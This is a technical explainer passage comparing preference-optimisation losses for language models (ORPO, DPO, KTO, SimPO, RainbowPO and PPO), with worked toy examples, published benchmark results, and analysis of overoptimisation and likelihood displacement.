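The factor δ resembles the weight in DPO's gradient. It is 0.5 when the two responses have equal odds, and it approaches 1 when the model strongly favours the rejected response and 0 when it strongly favours the chosen one. DPO's weight depends on how far the model has moved from the reference, whereas δ depends only on the model's current probabilities. If the rejected response has 10 times the odds of the chosen one, δ is 0.91, even if training has already halved that ratio from 20.

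The other factor, 1/(1 − P), multiplies each response's gradient separately. It grows with P, from 1.1 at P = 0.1 to 10 at P = 0.9. Hong and colleagues describe the opposite, writing that it amplifies the gradient when P is low. Under softmax, the gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks as that token becomes nearly certain, and the factor offsets this. In the toy model, raising A's score changes log P(A) at the rate 1 − P(A), and dividing by 1 − P(A) makes that rate exactly 1.

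The chosen response's gradient doesn't explode as its P approaches 1, because δ shrinks at the same time. With P at 0.9 for the chosen response and 0.3 for the rejected one, δ is 0.045 and the chosen response's 1/(1 − P) is 10, so their product is 0.45.

The odds term's first gradient with respect to the toy model's three scores is (−0.714, 0.714, 0). Multiplying it by λ = 0.1 and adding the SFT gradient of (−0.7, 0.3, 0.4) gives (−0.771, 0.371, 0.4). The resulting step is close to an ordinary SFT step, but it raises A's score and lowers B's slightly more.

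Larger values of λ change ORPO's effect considerably. Hong and colleagues trained the open model Mistral 7B with λ set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. At 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose and that of the rejected responses did not fall. At 0.5, the first rose and the second fell. At 1.0, both fell while the gap between them widened. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades, the model trained with λ = 1.0 did worse than the one trained with 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning. It did better on humanities, science and role-play questions, which have no single right answer.

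### Odds or probabilities

A simpler penalty would use the ratio of the two probabilities, P(y_w | x)/P(y_l | x), instead of the odds ratio. Hong and colleagues argue that this would push the rejected response down too hard. They drew 50,000 pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and found that the log odds ratios were more widely spread than the log probability ratios. Because the loss is a function of the log-ratio, a model trained with the probability ratio would need a more extreme contrast between the two responses to reach the same loss. In the toy case, the odds term was 0.195 when A was three times as probable as B. With the probability ratio, A would have to be 4.64 times as probable as B to give the same value.

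The two log-ratios differ by log [(1 − P(y_l | x))/(1 − P(y_w | x))], which is nearly zero if both probabilities are small:

| P of chosen | P of rejected | Probability ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 6 |

If ORPO used whole-response probabilities, the odds ratio and the probability ratio would be almost identical for any response of ordinary length. Using odds matters only because P is an average over tokens, and then mainly for responses to which the model already gives a fairly high P. Sampling probabilities uniformly exaggerates the difference, because half of them are then larger than 0.5.

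Much of the difference in spread is also only a matter of scale. For uniformly drawn probabilities, the standard deviation is 2.57 for the log odds ratio and 1.41 for the log probability ratio. Multiplying the log probability ratio by about 1.8 would make the standard deviations equal, but Hong and colleagues plotted it only with multipliers of 0.2 and 1.0.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, make the connection exact. Let Δ be log P(y_w | x) − log P(y_l | x). They prove that whenever Δ is positive, ORPO's odds term is at most

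−log σ(Δ / (1 − P(y_l | x)))

and that the two are nearly equal when Δ is small. This bound is a DPO-style loss with per-token averages, no reference model and a multiplier of 1/(1 − P(y_l | x)) in the place of β. The multiplier is 2 when the rejected response's P is 0.5 and 1.01 when it is 0.01. Odds therefore act roughly like a β that adjusts itself to each pair.

Hong and colleagues also compared the two ratios in training, with all other settings the same. The probability ratio quickly drove the rejected responses' average log-probability below −4 (a P of about 0.018). With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. This supports their claim that the odds ratio is gentler at those settings, but it doesn't show that a probability ratio with a suitable multiplier would do worse.

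### What the loss leaves out

ORPO has no KL penalty, and its loss does not include the starting model. Two models with the same probabilities have the same ORPO loss, even if one has moved much further from its starting point. The learning rate and the length of training still limit how far the weights move.

For a single pair, the loss approaches zero as P approaches 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. The toy model would end at (1, 0, 0) from any start and at any λ. If the labels conflict, the minimum is less extreme. When A is preferred to B in 70% of the labels and B to A in 30%, the lowest average loss at λ = 0.1 is at about (0.68, 0.32, 0). SFT on the chosen responses has its minimum at (0.7, 0.3, 0), so the odds term shifts the minimum only slightly. DPO's minimum on the same labels, with β = 0.1 and the usual starting model, makes A about 4,800 times as probable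 as B.

DPO's loss is the same for (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) and (0.09, 0.03, 0.88). Because of its SFT term, ORPO's loss is much lower for the first (0.818) than for the second (2.435), so it strongly favours the model that keeps A probable. The run at λ = 1.0 suggests that whether this stops the chosen response's probability from falling in practice depends on λ.

One purpose of the KL penalty is to preserve variety. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar they were, on a scale where 1 means identical. For Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights, the similarity between answers to the same prompt averaged 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after SFT followed by DPO. The similarity between answers to different prompts was 0.52 after ORPO and 0.60 after SFT and DPO, so the ORPO model's answers depended more on the prompt. The two models differed in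 many ways besides the KL penalty, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

### Log odds as an implicit reward

ORPO's second term has the same form as a reward-model loss, with log odds in place of the reward. If a and b are the odds of the preferred and rejected responses, then σ(log a − log b) equals a/(a + b), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with odds as each response's strength. Gorbatovski and colleagues use this reading to treat ORPO and DPO as methods that fit the same kind of comparison with different scores.

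The two scores can give very different predictions for the same model. At (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), A's log odds exceed B's by 1.53, which predicts that judges prefer A 82% of the time. DPO's implicit rewards at β = 0.1 differ by 0.11, which predicts 53%. The odds term therefore loses most of its effect on training early, while DPO continues to have a strong effect until the probabilities are much further apart.

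DPO's implicit reward is derived from the reinforcement learning objective, but ORPO's log odds are not, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out. A low ORPO loss means that the model imitates the chosen responses and ranks them above the rejected ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the model maximises any reward.

### The original experiments

Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, which contains about 61,000 preference pairs. They used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and set λ to 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. They trained Phi-2 and Llama 2 for up to ten passes through the data and kept the version of each with the lowest loss on held-out examples. They trained Mistral for one pass. For their own baselines, they ran one pass of SFT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, then up to three passes of DPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.1.

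The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline is text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in version 1 and GPT-4 in version 2.

| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2, SFT and DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 71.3% | 5.0% |
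| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 81.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Zephyr β (Mistral 7B, SFT and DPO) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO, cleaned data | 91.4% | 12.2% |

Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with reinforcement learning. Zephyr is an open model trained with SFT on other conversations and then DPO on UltraFeedback. ORPO matched these models with a single dataset and a single stage, which was a notable result in early 2024. This doesn't show that ORPO's loss is better than DPO's, because the leads over Zephyr on version 2 are 0.3 and 1.2 points, and each score has a standard error of about one point.

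The baselines that Hong and colleagues trained themselves are weak. After SFT alone, their Llama 2 model gave output they could not evaluate, and DPO did not fix this. They also ran DPO at five times the highest learning rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues later tried for it.

On smaller OPT models, a reward model with 1.3 billion weights compared the methods' responses. ORPO's win rate against DPO grew with the size of the model being trained:

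| Model | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO beat PPO in 66% to 86% of comparisons, but PPO training used a smaller reward model than the one that scored the results. Hong and colleagues did not test models with more than 7 billion weights.

### Later tests

Later comparisons gave DPO more careful tuning, and ORPO's advantage on the larger models disappeared. Meng and colleagues ran both methods from the same SFT models and searched for good settings for each. They report AlpacaEval 2 scores with a correction for the judge's preference for long answers:

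| Starting model | Before | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, their own SFT | 8.4% | 14.7% | 15.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, their own SFT | 6.2% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% | 28.5% | 40.3% |

The Instruct models are the developers' own chat versions. DPO scored higher in all four cases, narrowly on Mistral and clearly on Llama 3. ORPO scored higher on one harder benchmark, Arena-Hard, with Mistral 7B Instruct (20.8% to 16.3%). Zhao and colleagues found a larger gap after training Llama 3 8B Instruct for one pass. DPO raised the corrected score from 22.9% to 38.0%, and ORPO left it at 22.9%.

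Meng and colleagues mention in a footnote that ORPO did better from an SFT model than from a pretrained one, which goes against its main selling point. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this directly by separating the two parts of the loss. The odds term can be written as

−log P(y_w | x) − log(1 − P(y_l | x)) + log [P(y_w | x)(1 − P(y_l | x)) + P(y_l | x)(1 − P(y_w | x))]

The first piece of the expanded odds-ratio loss is already the SFT loss, so the separate SFT term might be redundant. The algebra alone doesn't establish this, because if the rejected response's P is zero, the last piece becomes log P(y_w | x) and cancels the first, and the odds-ratio loss no longer raises the chosen response's probability.

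The experiment was more persuasive. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in several ways, using its chosen responses for SFT, and tuned the learning rate for each:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected |
|---|---|
| Full ORPO loss from the pretrained model | 14.8% |
| SFT, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4% |
| SFT, then the odds term alone | 24.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% |

The odds term performs as well as DPO when it is trained in a separate stage, without the SFT term. Adding the SFT term back lowers the score by more than ten points, even when training starts from the same SFT model. Zhao and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 44.3% to 39.9%, when they added an SFT term to a version of DPO with per-token averages. One plausible reason is the learning rate. SFT worked well at 6 × 10⁻⁶ and the odds term at 5 × 10⁻⁷, but a single stage has to use one rate for both.

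Gorbatovski and colleagues also multiplied the log odds ratio by an adjustable β, as DPO does with its log-ratios. Tuning it added 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the 8-billion-weight model, where 0.5 worked best. With this change, whether a method used odds or DPO's reference ratio made no consistent difference to its results. On six mathematics benchmarks, which need no AI judge, the averages were almost the same:

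| Model | SFT | ORPO odds term | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2% | 29.7% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.0% | 32.8% | 32.8% |

The version of ORPO that matches DPO here adds a separate SFT stage and a β, and drops the SFT term, so it keeps only the odds and the absence of a reference model from the original. It also needs enough SFT data to match DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues cut the SFT set of about 208,000 conversations to between 1% and 5%, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did better. With about 10% of the set, every method reached at least 95% of its full-set score.

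## KTO, SimPO and how the objectives compare in practice

Most alternatives to DPO keep the general form of its loss and change one component. IPO replaces the logistic curve with a squared-error loss, and ORPO replaces the reference model with odds and an SFT term. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) scores each response by its average log-probability rather than its log-ratio against the reference model.

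### KTO and single responses

Approval or disapproval of a single response is cheaper and faster to collect than a preference pair. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss for these single-response labels. The loss takes its shape from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

Let r be log (π_θ/π_ref) for a response, which is DPO's implicit reward before the multiplication by β. The loss is

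good response: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

bad response: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad responses count, respectively. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model. If training raises the probability of a good response but also shifts the probabilities of all other responses, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves.

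Sampling responses to measure z₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt with the response to a different prompt in the same small batch, average the log-ratios and replace a negative result with zero. No gradient passes through z₀, so it affects only how much each example counts.

At the first step z₀ is zero. If the data contain both the chosen and rejected responses from a preference pair, their KTO gradients add up to half of DPO's gradient on that pair, so the two methods start in the same direction. They diverge on examples the model gets badly wrong. When the rejected response's implicit reward is higher than the chosen one's by 4, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.98 out of a possible 1. KTO's weight for a good response with β(r − z₀) = −4 is 0.018, only 7% of its maximum.

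Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps with noisy labels, because a response labelled "good" that the model rates very low may be mislabelled. It can also stop the model from learning from difficult but necessary examples. The researchers recommend KTO for approval data and for datasets with many more bad responses than good ones, and DPO for pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

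To test KTO, they split UltraFeedback's pairs into single responses and trained Zephyr's SFT model for one pass. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the SFT model scored 39.0%, DPO 40.0% and KTO 53.5%. KTO still scored 50.0% when trained on only one response from each pair. In another test, on Llama 7B, they discarded 90% of the good responses and raised λ_D to 13.3 to compensate. KTO still did better than DPO on the full data.

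### Why DPO's answers grow longer

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on two human-labelled datasets. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in Reddit summaries. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, and smaller values of β made them even longer.

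The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, which helps explain this. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the log-ratio of a 100-token response rises by 1 and that of a 300-token response by 3. So when chosen responses tend to be longer, training can easily widen the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses by favouring length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also traces the problem to a correlation between DPO's implicit reward and length, and its modified loss shortens answers by 10% to 40%.

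Long answers can also make a model look better than it is. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-weight models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in the answers. AlpacaEval 2 therefore corrects for length.

Their own remedy subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward in the reinforcement learning objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with that reward gives

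−log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)

where |y| is the length in tokens. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. Park and colleagues compared models that wrote answers of the same average length. Those with the penalty and a small β won nearly 20% more often on dialogue, and nearly 15% more often on summaries, than plain DPO with β = 0.5.

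### SimPO and average log-probability

SimPO deals with length by averaging. Its loss uses P, the geometric mean of the token probabilities that ORPO also uses:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β log P(y_w | x) − β log P(y_l | x) − γ)

If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 100-token response has a total log-probability of −69 and a 200-token response has −139, but the average per token is −0.69 for both. SimPO's β multiplies this average, so its usual values of 2 to 2.5 aren't comparable with DPO's 0.1.

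Meng and colleagues dropped the reference model partly because it plays no role when the finished model generates text. In their DPO-trained model, the implicit reward ranked many training pairs correctly, but in almost half of those pairs the chosen response had the lower average log-probability. SimPO trains on the average log-probability, so its reward and the average log-probability can't rank a pair differently.

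The target margin γ requires the chosen response to win by a set amount. For Mistral 7B they used β = 2 and γ = 1.6, so P for the chosen response must be 2.2 times P for the rejected one before the loss falls to 0.693, the value at which DPO's loss starts. Removing each part in turn shows that length normalisation matters most (scores are AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction):

| Training | Mistral 7B, their own SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct |
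|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

A model trained with SimPO but without length normalisation wrote long, repetitive text. DPO would not necessarily fail in the same way, because dividing by the reference model's probability already removes part of the length effect. The rank correlation between average log-probability and response length was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

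Like ORPO, SimPO has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence from that model stayed fairly small at low learning rates, though they acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. SimPO sometimes lowered mathematics scores. Mistral 7B Instruct's GSM8K score fell from 40.5% to 35.3% after SimPO, compared with 40.3% after DPO.

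The five objectives differ as follows:

| Method | Data | Reference model | Length normalisation | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | yes | no | no |
| IPO | pairs | yes | no | no |
| ORPO | pairs | no | yes | yes |
| KTO | single responses, good or bad | yes | no | no |
| SimPO | pairs | no | yes | no |

### Comparisons by Meng and Zhao

Meng and colleagues compared the methods from four starting models, and Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise on Llama 3 8B Instruct with pairs that the model had generated itself. ORPO did no better than DPO in any of these five comparisons. The others scored as follows on AlpacaEval 2, after one pass through the data:

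| Starting model | IPO | KTO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, own SFT | 11.8% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20.3% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, own SFT | 14.4% | 14.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meng) | 35.6% | 33.1% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Zhao) | 34.8% | 35.6% | 38.0% | 48.0% |

SimPO's lead may partly reflect unequal tuning. Meng and colleagues list ranges that allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. Their highest learning rate for KTO was 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. Even so, KTO kept its advantage over DPO in mathematics on the Mistral 7B model that Meng and colleagues took through SFT themselves, scoring 38.5% on GSM8K against DPO's 21.8%. On Mistral 7B Instruct, KTO did slightly worse than DPO.

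Training time also affects the comparison. When Zhao and colleagues trained for three passes and readjusted the settings, DPO rose from 38.0% to 43.7% and SimPO from 48.0% to 48.4%, which cut SimPO's lead from ten points to less than five.

### RainbowPO's ablations

Zhao and colleagues also added the proposed improvements to DPO one at a time. Their model generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and they trained for three passes over the data. The AlpacaEval 2 scores have standard errors of about 0.8 points.

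| Added component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| fixed margin | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| partly fixed reference | 40.2% | 47.5% |
| scaling by the reference model's uncertainty | 41.1% | 45.9% |
| pairs resampled to resemble the optimal model's output | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| IPO's squared loss | 39.5% | not tested |

Length normalisation gave the clearest gain of any single component and shortened the answers by about 10%. The fixed margin helped SimPO but did not help DPO. Zhao and colleagues explain this by treating the margin as a substitute for the reference model, which DPO already has. SimPO's loss is identical to that of length-normalised DPO with an imaginary reference model that favours every chosen response by the same factor per token. The "partly fixed reference" in the table blends the real reference model with this imaginary one,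 and with length normalisation the blend performs better than either alone.

RainbowPO combines length normalisation, the blended reference and the uncertainty scaling. With an adjusted learning-rate warm-up, it reached 51.7%. Removing length normalisation lowered the score by six points, more than removing any other part. However, the settings were tuned on the benchmark's own scores, so some of the ten-point gain over DPO may be specific to that benchmark and its judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the gain was six points.

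### How much depends on the loss

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most evenly tuned comparison. They gave eight losses the same SFT model and the same pairs, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Four of the losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. The table gives win rates for summaries by Llama 3.2 3B and for Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions:

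| Method | What the loss uses | Summaries, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | difference | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | difference | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | difference | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO's odds term, with β | difference | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | separate scores | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | separate scores | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | separate scores | 91.4% | 15.2% |
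| ASFT | separate scores | 87.2% | 13.5% |

On Arena-Hard, the confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so the test can't reliably rank DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO against each other. All four did better than the losses that score each response separately. If the kind of loss made no difference, these four would take the top four places by chance one time in 70. The pattern recurred on Mistral 7B but was not clear on Llama 3.2 3B. On the easy summarisation task, nearly every method scored above 90%.

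Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses with separate scores use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it has too little for either kind of loss to do well. Small experiments support this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis.

APO-Zero is a close stand-in for KTO, which was not among the eight. KTO becomes APO-Zero plus a constant when z₀ is zero and both weights are one, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting z₀ to zero after SFT on the same good responses. APO-Zero scored slightly below DPO on Arena-Hard and slightly above it on summaries, but neither difference is clear.

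The choice between DPO and its closest relatives thus matters less than the rest of the training recipe. ORPO's odds term matched DPO when it was trained alone in a separate stage after SFT. Tuning β alone raised ASFT's score by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 43.4 points on summarisation. A study that leaves a competing method's β at its default can therefore find a larger gap than any between the four difference-based losses.

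Skipping SFT hurts DPO in particular. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a DPO model without prior SFT rambled and invented whole conversations, while KTO on Llama 13B and 30B did about as well without SFT as with it.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation means that a model's reward keeps rising while the real quality of its answers stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using one reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on labels from the first, optimised against the second and tracked the score from the first.

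DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results can deteriorate in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. SLiC's loss stops falling once the gap between the preferred and rejected responses is wide enough. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate judged by GPT-4 first rose and then fell. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

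With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The win rates roughly followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b are fitted to the data, and the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the match shows a similar rise and fall but doesn't establish a common mechanism.

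Neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate. A developer therefore can't tell from the loss when to stop training and has to test the model's answers. Penalising length didn't prevent the decline.

DPO does not always peak early. Zhao and colleagues found that it still improved between the first and third passes. They trained a stronger model on pairs it had written itself, while the Pythia models learned from existing human-labelled summaries. Either difference could have affected the result.

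### DPO against PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why DPO led academic benchmarks while the developers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. They proved that any model ideal PPO can reach, using a reward model fitted to the preference pairs, also minimises the DPO loss. But some models that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached by ideal PPO, because the DPO loss doesn't include responses that appear in no pair. In their example, the starting model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only pair prefers the first response to the second. DPO can reach its lowest loss with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, where most of the probability is on the response that isn't in the pair.

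The example breaks one of DPO's assumptions because the reference model assigns the third response a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never does. The point still holds if that probability is one in a million. The same shift then produces a KL divergence of about 12, which is a penalty of 1.2 units of reward in the reinforcement learning objective at β = 0.1.

In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

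Xu and colleagues then improved PPO with larger batches, a reference model gradually updated towards the trained one, and advantage normalisation, which rescales the estimates of how much better each output did than expected to a common scale. This version beat DPO in every test, from dialogue to programming. Their 34-billion-weight model solved 22.4% of competition problems when it could write 1,000 programs and submit ten, against 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-weight model. Programming suits reinforcement learning because tests can check the answers, so this result is weaker evidence for tasks that depend on human taste.

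PPO's advantage probably comes from more than its loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained with PPO's loss, but replaced fresh samples with a fixed dataset and the learned reward with +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. This version matched DPO on every model except the largest, Llama 30B. That result suggests that fresh samples and a learned reward account for much of what full PPO adds.

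### Fresh samples for DPO

DPO can use fresh samples too. In iterated DPO, the developer samples several responses from the current model, has a reward model or another judge pick the best and the worst, trains on these pairs and repeats. The latest model can become the new reference model. Online DPO generates and labels pairs continually during training.

Fresh pairs address responses that the data don't cover. If the model starts to write a bad response often, that response will turn up in the new pairs and the judge can reject it. However, the developer again needs sampling and a judge during training, which DPO was meant to avoid, but still doesn't need PPO's critic network. The judge's errors also remain, and if it favours long answers, every round can reinforce that preference.

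Xu and colleagues' results on a safety dataset support this idea. DPO improved when they reduced the mismatch between the model's own outputs and the preference data. Sampling once from the starting model, as Meng and colleagues did for their Instruct models, takes less compute than resampling during training, but it only partly addresses the mismatch, and the pairs become outdated as the model changes. Gorbatovski and colleagues caution that their findings about different losses may not carry over to online training, since all their data were fixed in advance.

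### DPO in released models

Park and colleagues counted nine DPO-trained models among the top ten on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models in early 2024. Meta also used DPO for Llama 3. For the more recent, openly documented Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the Allen Institute ran SFT first, then DPO on preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

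## Why the chosen response can become less likely

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen responses often falls even as the preference loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss still improves because the log-probability of the rejected responses falls further, which widens the gap between the two. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if these other responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

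### What the two losses allow

A displaced state of the toy model shows how the two losses differ:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | ORPO loss, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 (start) | 0.693 | 1.273 |
| 0.45, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.640 | 0.818 |
| 0.10, 0.01, 0.89 (displaced) | 0.585 | 2.311 |

In the displaced state, A has lost two thirds of its probability, and the model gives answer C 89% of the time. This state still has the lowest DPO loss of the three, because A is now ten times as probable as B. The ORPO loss rises sharply because of its SFT term. It would be lower in the displaced state than in the starting state only if λ were above about 1.8.

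This proves that the DPO loss does not rule out displacement, but not that training leads to it. In this toy model training never would, because each DPO step raises A's score, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged, so A's probability can only go up. ORPO's higher loss does not guarantee that a real network will avoid displacement either, since the chosen responses became less probable when Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with λ = 1.0.

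Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, whose drift penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any inside it, the optimum of this second objective cuts every response in the dataset to at most 1/e, or 37%, of its original probability. In the toy case, A and B would both end at 0.11 or lower, as they do in the displaced state. Minimising the DPO loss is compatible with either objective, so the outcome depends on the network.

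### How shared weights lower both responses

Suppose A is "No", B is "Never" and C is "Yes", and training can change only one number, h. Raising h by 1 adds 1 to A's score, nothing to B's and 2 to C's. Training can therefore make A more probable relative to B only by raising h, which also makes C more probable relative to A. When h has risen by 2.3, A is ten times as probable as B and the DPO loss is 0.585, but the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.069, 0.007 and 0.924.

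Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give the general condition. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A DPO step moves the weights along g_w − g_l, so for a small step the chosen response's log-probability changes by a positive multiple of

|g_w|² − g_w · g_l

The dot product g_w · g_l multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it is large when the two gradients point the same way. The chosen response becomes less probable if g_w · g_l is larger than |g_w|², the dot product of g_w with itself. In the example with one weight, the starting gradients are −0.1 for A and −1.1 for B, so |g_w|² − g_w · g_l is 0.01 − 0.11, or −0.10, and A becomes less probable. The log-ratio between the responses changes by a multiple of |g_w − g_l|², which is never negative. DPO therefore guarantees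 that the chosen response gains relative to the rejected one, but the chosen response's own probability can still fall.

For the chosen response to become less likely, the rejected response's gradient must overlap with the chosen response's gradient and also be longer. If the two gradients have the same length, their dot product can't exceed |g_w|², however similar they are. The rejected response's gradient is more likely to be longer when that response has more tokens or less probable ones. The sign of the expression above can also change during training. When Jian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B, it went from positive to negative, and the probability of the chosen responses first rose slowly and then fell.

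### Similar hidden representations

Razin and colleagues trace the overlap to the network's hidden representations. Before it predicts a token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector and the hidden vector.

When each response is a single token, DPO pushes the hidden vector along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' output vectors. The tokens whose output vectors point most strongly in that direction gain the most. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar output vectors, the subtraction removes most of what the vectors share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token. In Google's Gemma 2B, the difference "No" minus "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No"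 and a component of length 3.14 at right angles to it.

They tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Each model first went through SFT on the chosen tokens and then through DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
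|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The shift in the third row is benign, because "yes" means the same as "Yes". Some of the other shifts are catastrophic. Because there is only one prompt and each response is one token, neither conflicts between training examples nor the complications of long text can be the cause.

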